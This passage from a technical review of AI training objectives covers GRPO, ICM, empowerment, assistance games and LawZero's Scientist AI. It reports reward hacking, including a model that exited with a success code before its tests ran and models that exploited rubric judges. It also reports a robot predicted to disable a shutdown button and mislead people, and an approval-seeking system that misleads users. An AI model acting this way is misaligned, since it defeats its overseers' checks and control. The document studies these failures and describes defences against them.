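| Always B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Always C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One third each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best policy is to give each response one third of the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if both players use it, neither can gain by switching. Every other mixture wins less than half the time against some response. For example, a policy that gives A 50% of the time, B 25% and C 25% wins only 47.5% of the time against C.

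The objective changes here. Without a KL penalty, no fixed set of scores picks out the equal mixture, just as none picks out a target average. With a penalty, DPO's rearranged formula shows that every policy, including the equilibrium, is optimal for some reward. But a designer would have to know the equilibrium first to construct that reward, because fitting scores to the comparisons doesn't find the equilibrium.

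Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also represents a divided public better. In one of their examples, three groups with different tastes make up 30%, 35% and 35% of annotators. A model that maximises a learned reward without a penalty always gives the same response, and a slight change in the groups' sizes can change which one. At the equilibrium, the model gives the three responses 30%, 35% and 35% of the time, and these percentages change only slightly when the groups' sizes do. This variety is an advantage, but an individual user still gets a response at random. If the prompt reveals what that user likes, following it would serve them better.

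To train a model this way, developers sample one response from the current policy and one from an opponent, and use the preference model's prediction as the reward. One version uses a blend of the current and starting policies as the opponent. In the simplest version, the policy plays against itself. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this self-play is equivalent to a version of IPO that samples new responses. The paper proves that self-play converges but finds that it may be unstable, and adds a stabilising step.

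Nash learning doesn't give each response a single score, but it still relies on a learned preference model. If that model wrongly predicts that a fourth response, D, beats each of the others 60% of the time, the equilibrium is to give D every time. Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarization and used another language model to judge the summaries, so their experiments don't show whether people would prefer them.

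### Rewards from automatic checks

With verifiable rewards, a response typically gets 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails. Training still maximises expected reward, with or without a KL penalty, but doesn't need a network to estimate whether an answer is right. According to Lambert, preference training mainly shapes style, while verifiable rewards improve performance in areas where a program can check the answer.

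Many developers train on such rewards with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = ( reward − group average ) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Earlier methods usually trained a second network to predict the average reward, but the group average replaces that network. The advantages for a group of eight answers are as follows.

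| Correct answers | Average reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, so developers need problems of intermediate difficulty.

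Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training optimises. If p is the chance of solving a problem, plain reinforcement learning follows the gradient of p. With large groups, and ignoring the limits GRPO places on the size of each update, GRPO instead follows the gradient of 2 · arcsin( √p ). One more percentage point on a problem the model solves 1% of the time then counts five times as much as on one it solves half the time. This weighting may be desirable, but it means that training no longer optimises the average success rate, so some versions leave out the division.

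Programs can automatically check mathematics problems with known answers, code with unit tests, formal proofs, and simple requirements such as a word limit. Most of these checks test less than developers want. A model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, and a Lean proof can be valid even if its formal statement doesn't match the intended question.

Unit tests are especially easy to game because they cover only a few inputs. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the test inputs are 2, 7, 9 and 12. A function that returns "true" for 2 and 7 and "false" for everything else passes all four tests. A model with access to the test environment can also interfere with the tests. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a reasoning model had learned during training to end the program with a success code before all the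 tests had run.

To check whether a model is learning the training tests instead of the task, developers can run its code on extra tests that it never sees, in an environment it can't alter. If the pass rate rises on the training tests but stays flat on the hidden ones, the model is probably learning the tests.

### Rubrics bring back a learned judge

No program can check whether medical advice is clear and complete, so developers have a language model grade each response against a rubric, with criteria such as "tells the patient when to see a doctor". The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A specific criterion is easier to judge than overall quality, but the judge is still a learned model, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that models in training exploit such a judge's mistakes.

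GRPO can amplify those mistakes on hard prompts. If all eight answers are bad and the judge passes one by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. A sensible compromise is to use a program to check whatever it can, such as length or whether a quotation appears in the source, and use the judge for the rest.

### Labels that predict one another

In *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), a pretrained model labels the training data without any human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced it for tasks where people can't judge answers reliably. Each example is a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful than Response B", and the model has to label it true or false. The method looks for a set of labels with a high value of

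U = α · Σ log P( label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims ) − number of contradictions

The first term is high if the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
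3. Find contradictions, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both being true, and change labels to remove them.
4. Keep the new labels if U has risen. If it has fallen, keep them only with a small probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

The first term alone has a trivial optimum, in which every label is the same. Suppose there are two pairs of opposite claims. With sensible labels, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9, and the logarithms add up to −0.42. If all four labels are "true", the pattern is easier to continue, so the model might give each label a probability of 0.98, which raises the sum to −0.08.

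Subtracting contradictions may not be enough to prevent this. With α = 50, the researchers' starting value, sensible labels score −21. The all-true labels score −4 before the penalty and −8 after it, because the formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs twice. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U left many contradictions, so the search also removes them directly. Without the consistency rules, the search almost always ended with identical labels on the helpfulness task, but rarely did so on questions about common misconceptions. Their rule for mathematics only forbids marking two different answers as true, so marking every solution false would not break it.

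The labels worked well in the main experiments, which used Llama models.

| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one annotator per example) |
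| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) |

On the last task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time. The test labels for helpfulness came from a majority of four people, so ICM's advantage there is only over single annotators. To show where ICM fails, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem did not include mentioning the sun.

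They also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model used in production gave this assistant about the same average score as one trained with production-quality human labels. It was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. ICM replaced the human labels, but the assistant still learned from a reward model, so reward hacking remained a risk.

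### Later checks on coherence

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation of why such methods work. They define coherence as the probability of all the answers together, computed one after another:

log P( y₁ ) + log P( y₂ | y₁ ) + log P( y₃ | y₁, y₂ ) + …

where each probability also depends on the question. A set of answers that is probable under the pretrained model is also easy to compress, so maximising coherence favours simple patterns over arbitrary ones. The researchers prove that, when some true labels are available, a preference for such patterns gives the best worst-case guarantee of its kind if the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produced the data. Pretraining supplies the supervision, which also means that a widespread misconception can be perfectly coherent.

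ICM's score is similar, but it allows circular support, where each label looks likely because of the others. Suppose the model gives two "false" labels a joint probability of 0.88, two "true" labels 0.10, and each mixed pair 0.01. If one label is "true", the other has a 91% chance of being "true" as well. The corresponding figure for "false" is only slightly higher, at 99%, even though two "false" labels are almost nine times as likely as two "true" ones.

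Simpler methods achieve most of ICM's gains. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) tests bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round become the examples in its prompt for the next. Bootstrapping combined with consistency rules closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on true labels. Even examples with random labels closed 62% to 96% of the gap, so the benchmarks mostly required the model to understand the task.

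When the researchers increased the number of training examples from about 2,000 to 30,000, training with true labels improved accuracy by around 10 points, while the accuracy of the unsupervised methods mostly stayed the same or fell to near chance. The researchers did not test ICM itself at that size.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then collapsed to 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. In the test on misconceptions, they found that the consistency rule leaked information about the true labels. It required answers with the same true label to get the same predicted label, so one obvious answer could reveal the others. The 90.9% in the table is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. ICM is also hard to scale because its computation grows with the square of the number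 of examples. Anthropic adds that the basic method can't handle long inputs, because it has to fit many examples into one prompt.

The most serious problem is that a set of labels can be coherent without being about truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested simple classifiers that read a model's activations, along with bootstrapping, a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods, including bootstrapping, sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

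The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements as on mathematics. This is a particular concern for work such as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei), which applies ICM to moral questions.

Canavan and colleagues point out that these failures can stay hidden, because people most need unsupervised labels when they have no true labels to compare them with. As a partial check, developers can still add an irrelevant feature to the data at random, such as a character's agreement, and measure how often the labels follow it.

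## Increasing what the user is able to do

Some researchers want to train an assistant to increase the user's empowerment, which is how much the user's actions can influence what happens later. Unlike methods that use preferences, automatic checks or coherent labels, this one doesn't depend on establishing which answer is right. For example, a robot that unlocks a door helps its owner reach any room beyond it, without having to guess which one the owner wants to enter.

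### Influence in bits

Let A be the user's action, s the current situation and S′ a later one. The mutual information between action and outcome is

I(A; S′ | s) = Σ p(a) · p(s′ | s, a) · log₂( p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s) )

summed over all actions a and outcomes s′, where p(s′ | s) is the outcome's probability before anyone knows the action. Suppose a user has two buttons, each of which reliably produces its own outcome, and presses them equally often. Knowing the button raises the outcome's probability from 1/2 to 1, so the mutual information is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Four such buttons give 2 bits. Four buttons with only two outcomes between them give 1 bit, and two buttons that each produce the other's outcome 10% of the time give 0.53 bits.

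The standard definition, set out in *Empowerment* (2013), takes the highest value over all choices of p(a), so it measures what the user could do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "effective empowerment", which depends on how the user actually behaves and is easier to estimate. A user with two working buttons who always presses the same one has an empowerment of 1 bit but an effective empowerment of zero. An assistant could therefore raise effective empowerment by making the user less predictable, without giving them any new options.

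Myers and colleagues prove that the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the user's average reward, so high empowerment guarantees some average reward. The proof assumes that the user's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable, that the user tends to choose better actions, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. The average covers all possible goals, so the theorem does not guarantee any reward for a particular user's goal.

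In the video game Overcooked, an assistant trained to increase what the user is able to do helped a simulated cook earn 91 points in a cramped kitchen. The cook earned 69 with an assistant that moved at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's reward.

### Empower: write the predictable part, then stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Their method, Empower, works as follows:

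1. Take a program that a person has written and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to compute the probability of the text after the cut, token by token.
3. Find the longest continuation for which −log₂ of its probability stays below a threshold η.
4. Fine-tune the assistant to write that continuation and stop.

Suppose the text before the cut ends with "for i in".

| Next token | Its probability | Probability of the continuation so far | −log₂ of that |
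|---|---|---|---|
| range | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| ( | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| n | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| ): | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| total | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.99 |

At η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above 80%, so the assistant learns to write "range(n):" and leave the body of the loop to the programmer. At η = 4, the threshold is about 6%, so the assistant would continue past "total". The reasoning is that typing predictable text gives a programmer little influence over the program, and if the assistant types it, the programmer gets to the next real decision sooner.

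### What the training step optimises

Empowerment does not appear in the training loss. The procedure is supervised fine-tuning on selected text, and the new part is the rule that selects it. The link to empowerment is a bound:

I( next token; future text ) = H( next token ) − H( next token | future text ) ≤ H( next token )

where every term also depends on the text so far. H is entropy, the average of −log₂ p, which is low when the next token is predictable. To get from this bound to the procedure, Ellis and colleagues make several assumptions:

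- Only the influence of the user's next token counts, not that of later ones.
- The −log₂ p of the one token that the program contains can stand in for an average over everything the user might have typed.
- A language model's probabilities can stand in for the user's. In the experiments, this model did not see the problem the program was meant to solve.
- The user would accept a suggestion that matches the text in the dataset.

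The bound supports having the assistant write predictable text, because such text has low empowerment. It doesn't show that the assistant stops at an important decision, since the next token may be unpredictable either because it determines the algorithm or because it is an arbitrary variable name. If the future text includes the token itself, H(next token | future text) is zero, and empowerment only measures how unpredictable the token is. The rule "write what you are sure of, then stop" would lead to the same procedure.

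### Results with simulated and real programmers

Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 programming-contest problems for training. A language model wrote the solutions, and the same model simulated the programmer in the tests, where it could accept or reject each suggestion and then write at most ten tokens of its own. The table gives the percentage of 554 problems solved, with standard errors of one to two percentage points.

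| Assistant; simulated programmer | Empower | Fine-tuned on next 10 tokens | Fine-tuned on next 20 | Untrained, 10-token cap | Untrained, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B; Gemma 27B | 17.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 8B; Gemma 27B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 14B; Gemma 27B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama 8B; Llama 70B | 28.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Qwen 8B; Llama 70B | 21.8 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
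| Qwen 14B; Llama 70B | 24.9 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 17.4 | 16.1 |

The fixed-length baselines use the same loss and the same programs as Empower, so the large gap between them must come from where the training text ends. The paper's headline gain of 192% is over a fine-tuned baseline of this kind. The gain over the better untrained assistant in each row ranges from 10% to 175%, and the smallest is within the margin of error. A useful further baseline would apply the same probability threshold to the untrained model's suggestions, to show whether fine-tuning is necessary.

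Acceptance rates alone would have been misleading. With Llama 70B as the programmer, it accepted 54% of the untrained Llama assistant's suggestions under the ten-token cap and only 32% of Empower's, but solved far more problems with Empower. The researchers therefore also score each correct program as

0.999^( 0.1 · tokens read + 0.5 · tokens written )

and give incorrect ones zero. A correct program that required reading 1,000 suggested tokens and writing 200 scores 0.82. Empower had the highest average on this measure in all six rows.

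In a double-blind study, 18 people worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was Llama 8B trained with Empower at η = 4, and the other was Llama 8B without that training, with suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more, and 61% found its suggestions more relevant, though the relevance result could be due to chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of the Empower assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other's. The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other.

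These figures imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions with Empower and 21 without it, so people preferred the assistant that contributed less often. That fits the aim of leaving decisions to the programmer. But Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, and the study included no fine-tuned baseline, so people might have been just as happy with an assistant that had a tighter length limit. The reported results don't show whether participants solved more of the problem.

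### Learning the goal by acting

Assistance games take the opposite approach to the user's goal. The user and the assistant share a reward that depends on a goal θ, but only the user knows θ. The assistant maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R( sₜ, user's action, assistant's action; θ ) ]

where γ discounts later rewards and the average covers all the goals the user might have. Suppose a request has two readings, a correct result is worth 1, a wrong one −1, and a clarifying question costs 0.1. If the likelier reading has a probability of 60%, acting at once is worth 0.2 on average and asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant asks. Above 95%, it acts.

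Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant this way to help build houses in Minecraft, where there were over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. The assistant gained a point for each correct block and lost a point for each wrong one. Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly taught it to do nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the design and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to search for good moves.

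With a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant fine-tuned to imitate a human helper reduced them only to 241. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, and an expert human helper 4.0. When a player removed one misplaced block, AssistanceZero would often remove similar ones.

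Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in a game. They suggest training chat assistants with one language model that plays a user with a hidden task and another that judges whether the conversation completed the task. The judge would be a learned reward, so it would carry the usual risk of reward hacking. The main difference from RLHF is that the assistant doesn't know the goal and is rewarded for the whole conversation, which gives it a reason to ask questions.

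### Counting the goals people could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also leave the user's actual goal unknown, but count how many possible goals the user could reach:

power = log₂ Σ V(g)²

V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it, according to a model of how people behave. Two certain options give 1 bit, as before. Four options that each work half the time give log₂(4 × 1/4), or zero bits, because squaring the probabilities gives unreliable options less weight.

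Because the model of behaviour allows for mistakes, adding options to a menu can reduce a person's power. Suppose a person picks the option they want from a menu of k with probability e² / (e² + k − 1). Their power is then 0.63 bits with two options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty. An assistant that maximised standard empowerment would instead offer as many options as possible.

The objective combines people's power, measured in bits, by adding −2^(−power) for each person, then sums the results over time with some further exponents. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is −1. If one of them falls to zero bits, that person's term alone is −1, so no gain for the other can make up for the loss. The robot favours higher-scoring actions but doesn't always take the best one. Like the aspiration-based agents that aim for a target, it plans with a given model of the world.

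In five training runs in a small grid world, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the person's way. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) also derives other behaviour from simple models. For example, if people give the wrong command 10% of the time, the robot asks for one confirmation before it obeys.

The same analysis predicts that the robot will usually let people pause it but will disable a button that destroys it, because destruction would permanently end its help. It might also mislead people about one another if this helped them reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call such behaviour undesirable, since it occurs only when it raises measured human power. But the measure or the world model may be wrong, and that is when people need to be able to shut the system down.

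### Options that nobody wants

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that empowerment can favour useless choices. An editor with four labelled buttons that produce the only four documents its users need would give them 2 bits of empowerment, while an editor with 1,024 background colours and no documents would give them 10. If someone rewired the four buttons so that each produced the wrong document, empowerment would still be 2 bits, although users who trusted the labels would never get what they wanted.

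Measuring how often people would attain their goals avoids both faults, but someone has to choose which goals to count, and an assistant could game that choice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any measure they study is a safe objective by itself.

People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that protected options might discourage having the child. One reply is that being able to make a lasting commitment is itself a form of power. Heitzig and Potham's robot eventually carries out irreversible requests, because otherwise the person could never reach goals that depend on them. It still has an incentive to delay, since the person keeps the choice while it waits.

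### Power at someone else's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that moves boxes around a small grid to help one simulated user while a bystander pursues other goals. The table shows how often the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
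|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

So the problem also arises when the assistant infers the user's goal, and goal inference was much worse than empowerment once the assistant had more control. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and so froze the bystander. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, which left less reason to freeze them.

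One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the bystander had lost power, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The designer still has to decide how much each person counts, and an assistant may not know who else its actions affect.

### Users who want the task finished

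An assistant that writes one line and stops may be useless to someone who asks for a complete program. This is a strong objection to Empower's procedure, but not to the definition of empowerment. An assistant that reliably completes any of four tasks on request gives its user 2 bits of empowerment, the same as four working buttons. Delegating can increase what a person is able to do, as long as the assistant does what they asked.

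When a user is trying to learn, doing the task for them can defeat its purpose. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) simulates students who ask for guidance without the answer, and gives high scores to assistants that help them work it out.

Users' ratings are a poor guide to when delegation does harm. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up.

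The researchers note that this could reflect a real wish to defer, and they don't treat deference or lost skills as harmful in themselves. However, some users later regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Mutual information would not detect this harm either, because the message had its effect whether or not it expressed what the sender valued. To find such cases, developers would have to ask users later whether they stand by what they did.

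## Training a predictor and giving it no reward

Rewarding an assistant for its effects on people, whether their approval or their greater empowerment, gives it an incentive to influence them. Some researchers would therefore drop the reward stage and train a system only to predict or explain. They would then ask it which action would be best, or how likely an action is to cause harm.

### Scientist AI

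The most developed proposal of this kind is the "Scientist AI" described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Its world model generates theories to explain data, and its inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and support research on building more capable AI safely.

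LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, is developing the idea. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a design that works in four steps:

1. Software sorts the training data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results count as facts. Everything else becomes a record that a certain source made a certain statement.
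2. A network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement y is true, given a context x.
3. For harder questions, a second network, the Explainer, suggests hypotheses that bear on the answer. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is and averages its answer over them.
4. Before releasing an answer, a program asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the risk of a specified harm. If the increase is too large, the program withholds the answer.

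Whenever a source claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its hypotheses. The Predictor therefore assigns separate probabilities to X being true and to someone having said X. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* compares this to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

### The training objective

The Predictor Q should match a Bayesian posterior, which is what a prior set of beliefs P₀ becomes after taking account of the data D:

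P(y | x, D) = P₀(x, y and D) / P₀(x and D)

The training objective J(Q) must be zero when Q equals this posterior and positive otherwise. Next-token loss is lowest when Q matches the frequencies in the text, which can be very different from the posterior. Suppose ten texts answer a yes-or-no question, and six of them repeat a common mistake. The prior gives both answers even odds, and each independent source is right 70% of the time.

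| Method | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 40% |
| Posterior, if all ten texts are independent | 16% |
| Posterior, if the six mistaken texts copied one source | 93% |

Explaining the texts can be much better than copying them, or worse, depending on the system's beliefs about its sources. Those beliefs must come from the prior and the rest of the data.

Bengio and colleagues state what J must achieve but give no formula for it, and they give only a list of requirements for sorting the data. Computing the posterior exactly is impossible at this scale, so a developer would need a loss that trains the Predictor to approximate the posterior without having it as a label. One obvious candidate, a loss that only rewards high probabilities for recorded statements, would be lowest for a Predictor that called everything true, because every record in the dataset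 is a true statement. Requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one would rule this out, but would not determine the probability of a claim that nobody has checked.

The network could also learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "most people would say X". Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the intended meaning because one fact about the world can explain many measurements and reports. This is more plausible for chemistry than for politics, where a speaker's ideology also explains many statements, and where Canavan and colleagues found that unsupervised methods sorted claims by political leaning instead of truth. Developers could look for this fault by asking the network about the same claim in both forms, and by checking whether it gives the same answer to paraphrases and translations.

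### What LawZero has built and tested

By November 2026 LawZero had published no results from a trained Scientist AI. The experiments in its list of research found that existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when someone has disturbed their internal activations. This is relevant to whether a model could tell that it is in training, but it does not test Scientist AI's new training objective. *How to keep AI in check?*, a Be Giant news feature from November 2026, describes the system as still being built.

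According to LawZero (2026), Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million, and in July NVIDIA donated computing power for training and evaluating the project's main components.

The Predictor is designed not to start from a pretrained language model, so a developer can't build one by converting an existing assistant. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a pretrained model on sorted data could still give useful evidence about the approach. That would be the least expensive first experiment.

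### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

A predictor with no reward can still affect the world if people act on its answers. Suppose it publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 10% of the time. If the figure is 50% or higher, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. With no forecast, depositors rely on rumours and the bank fails 20% of the time.

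| Published forecast | Chance of failure after publication | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 |
| None | 20% | – |

Both forecasts are accurate once published, but the second has a much lower loss because publishing it makes the outcome nearly certain. Training the predictor on what happened after each publication would teach it to forecast the collapse and so cause it.

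The main remedy in Scientist AI is to train only on a fixed dataset. Results from after release can't affect the current training run, even for choosing between saved versions, though they can be added to the dataset for a later run. The loss then gives the model no incentive to make its own predictions come true. That incentive would return if a company retrained every month and kept whichever version had forecast best since its release, so the rule also has to cover product decisions.

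A fixed dataset doesn't determine which forecast to publish. The 2025 proposal is to predict what would happen if the AI did not exist or had no effect on the world. In the example, that forecast is 20%, which is correct under that assumption, but publishing it lowers the actual chance to 10%.

The 2026 design instead looks for a forecast q that stays correct after publication:

q = Q( failure | do( publish q ) )

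Here "do" means that the Predictor treats publishing a forecast as an action that can change the future but is not evidence about the past. Both 10% and 99% satisfy the equation, so a separate program chooses between them by an explicit rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with less expected harm. Sometimes no forecast satisfies the equation. For example, forecasting a traffic jam at 50% or more might send drivers elsewhere and cut its chance to 20%, while any lower forecast would leave the chance at 80%. The program would then publish 50%, the least inconsistent forecast, which is still 30 points too high.

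The last remedy is to withhold the answer. The program compares the log-odds of harm, ln( p / (1 − p) ), if the answer is released and if it is withheld. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work and a 30% chance that saying so would cause harm, so the program withholds the answer. If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by 3.75.

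With a threshold of 0.5, this rule allows an answer that raises the risk from 30% to 40% but blocks one that raises it from one in a million to one in 10,000. Small increases can also add up, so twenty answers that each add 0.4 would raise a risk of one in 10,000 to 23%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that limiting each answer does not guarantee a limit on the total. They also assume that silence is the safe default, which is false for the bank, where publishing 10% halves the risk of failure.

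### Could training produce a predictor that steers anyway?

Removing the reward for steering outcomes doesn't prove that the trained network won't steer them. Bengio and colleagues require training to be "consequence-invariant". Roughly, if two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping their labels should not change the training. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where any forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself true. An invariant predictor must treat up and down as mirror images, so it can't push the number towards 10 from both sides. It could still push the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection depends on which symmetries the prior contains.

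In one proposed test for steering, an experimenter asks a model whether the next card put on a table will be a heart. The experimenter tells it that the card will be the queen of hearts if it answers "yes" and a random card from the pack if it answers "no". "Yes" is always correct and "no" is correct three times in four, so a system that steers towards being right should answer "yes". But an honest predictor might answer "yes" too. If it assigns probability p to answering "yes", its estimated chance of a heart is p + (1 − p)/4, which exceeds one half whenever p is above one third. The test therefore needs a separate measurement of the probability the model assigns to answering "yes".

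For the Predictor as a whole, Bengio and colleagues prove that at every step of training

P( dangerous Predictor ) ≤ C · R

The chance that training produces a dangerous network is at most R times C. R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000. The bound depends on the values of R and C, which nobody can compute at present.

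The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one illustration, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 100 risky replies for each of 100 users. If 1% of networks made each error, independently of the others, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues do not assume independence in the theorem, and real networks rarely make independent errors. A network could misjudge all 10,000 replies because it underestimates the harm of flattery. If 1% of networks did this, R would be at least 1%.

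Attackers could search for dangerous networks among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute a low estimate of R, but the estimate could still be wrong if they found none. The theorem also measures danger using the posterior's probabilities, so it offers no protection against a hazard that the data do not reveal.

### Asking for the best action

A simpler design uses ordinary pretraining and then fine-tuning on questions and answers, with no reinforcement learning. At each step, a program describes the situation and the operator's goals to the model, asks it for the best action, and carries out that action. Because the training answers come largely from people, "best" in practice means the action people will judge best in hindsight. To let the model exceed human knowledge, developers would add questions whose answers became known only later.

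If a system picks the action with the highest predicted approval, that prediction acts as a hidden reward model. Suppose one action would solve the user's problem and has an 80% chance of approval, while another would mislead the user and has a 99% chance. The system would mislead the user, even though it was never trained with a reward. One suggested remedy is to train on examples such as text games that a player can win by exploiting a bug. The examples would give the legitimate move as the right answer, and earlier versions of the model and a person would vet new ones. This resembles consent-based training, and it would miss any problem that all of these reviewers miss.

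Shah (2019) argues in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that even a superintelligent system need not pursue goals, because a program can select actions without rating their consequences. Shah's alternatives include a system that follows instructions with common sense and a collection of services that each do short, limited tasks. In the comments on the post, Shah adds that a logic engine has no goals, but that asking it which action would maximise some function and then acting on the answer produces goal-directed behaviour.

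Likewise, whether a system that includes a learned predictor is an agent depends on the question the predictor is given and how its answer is used.

| Question to the predictor | Use of the answer | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is this plan to cause harm? | Block or allow someone else's plan | Filters |
| What would a careful engineer do next? | Do it | Imitates |
| Which plan is most likely to succeed? | Do it | Maximises a learned score |

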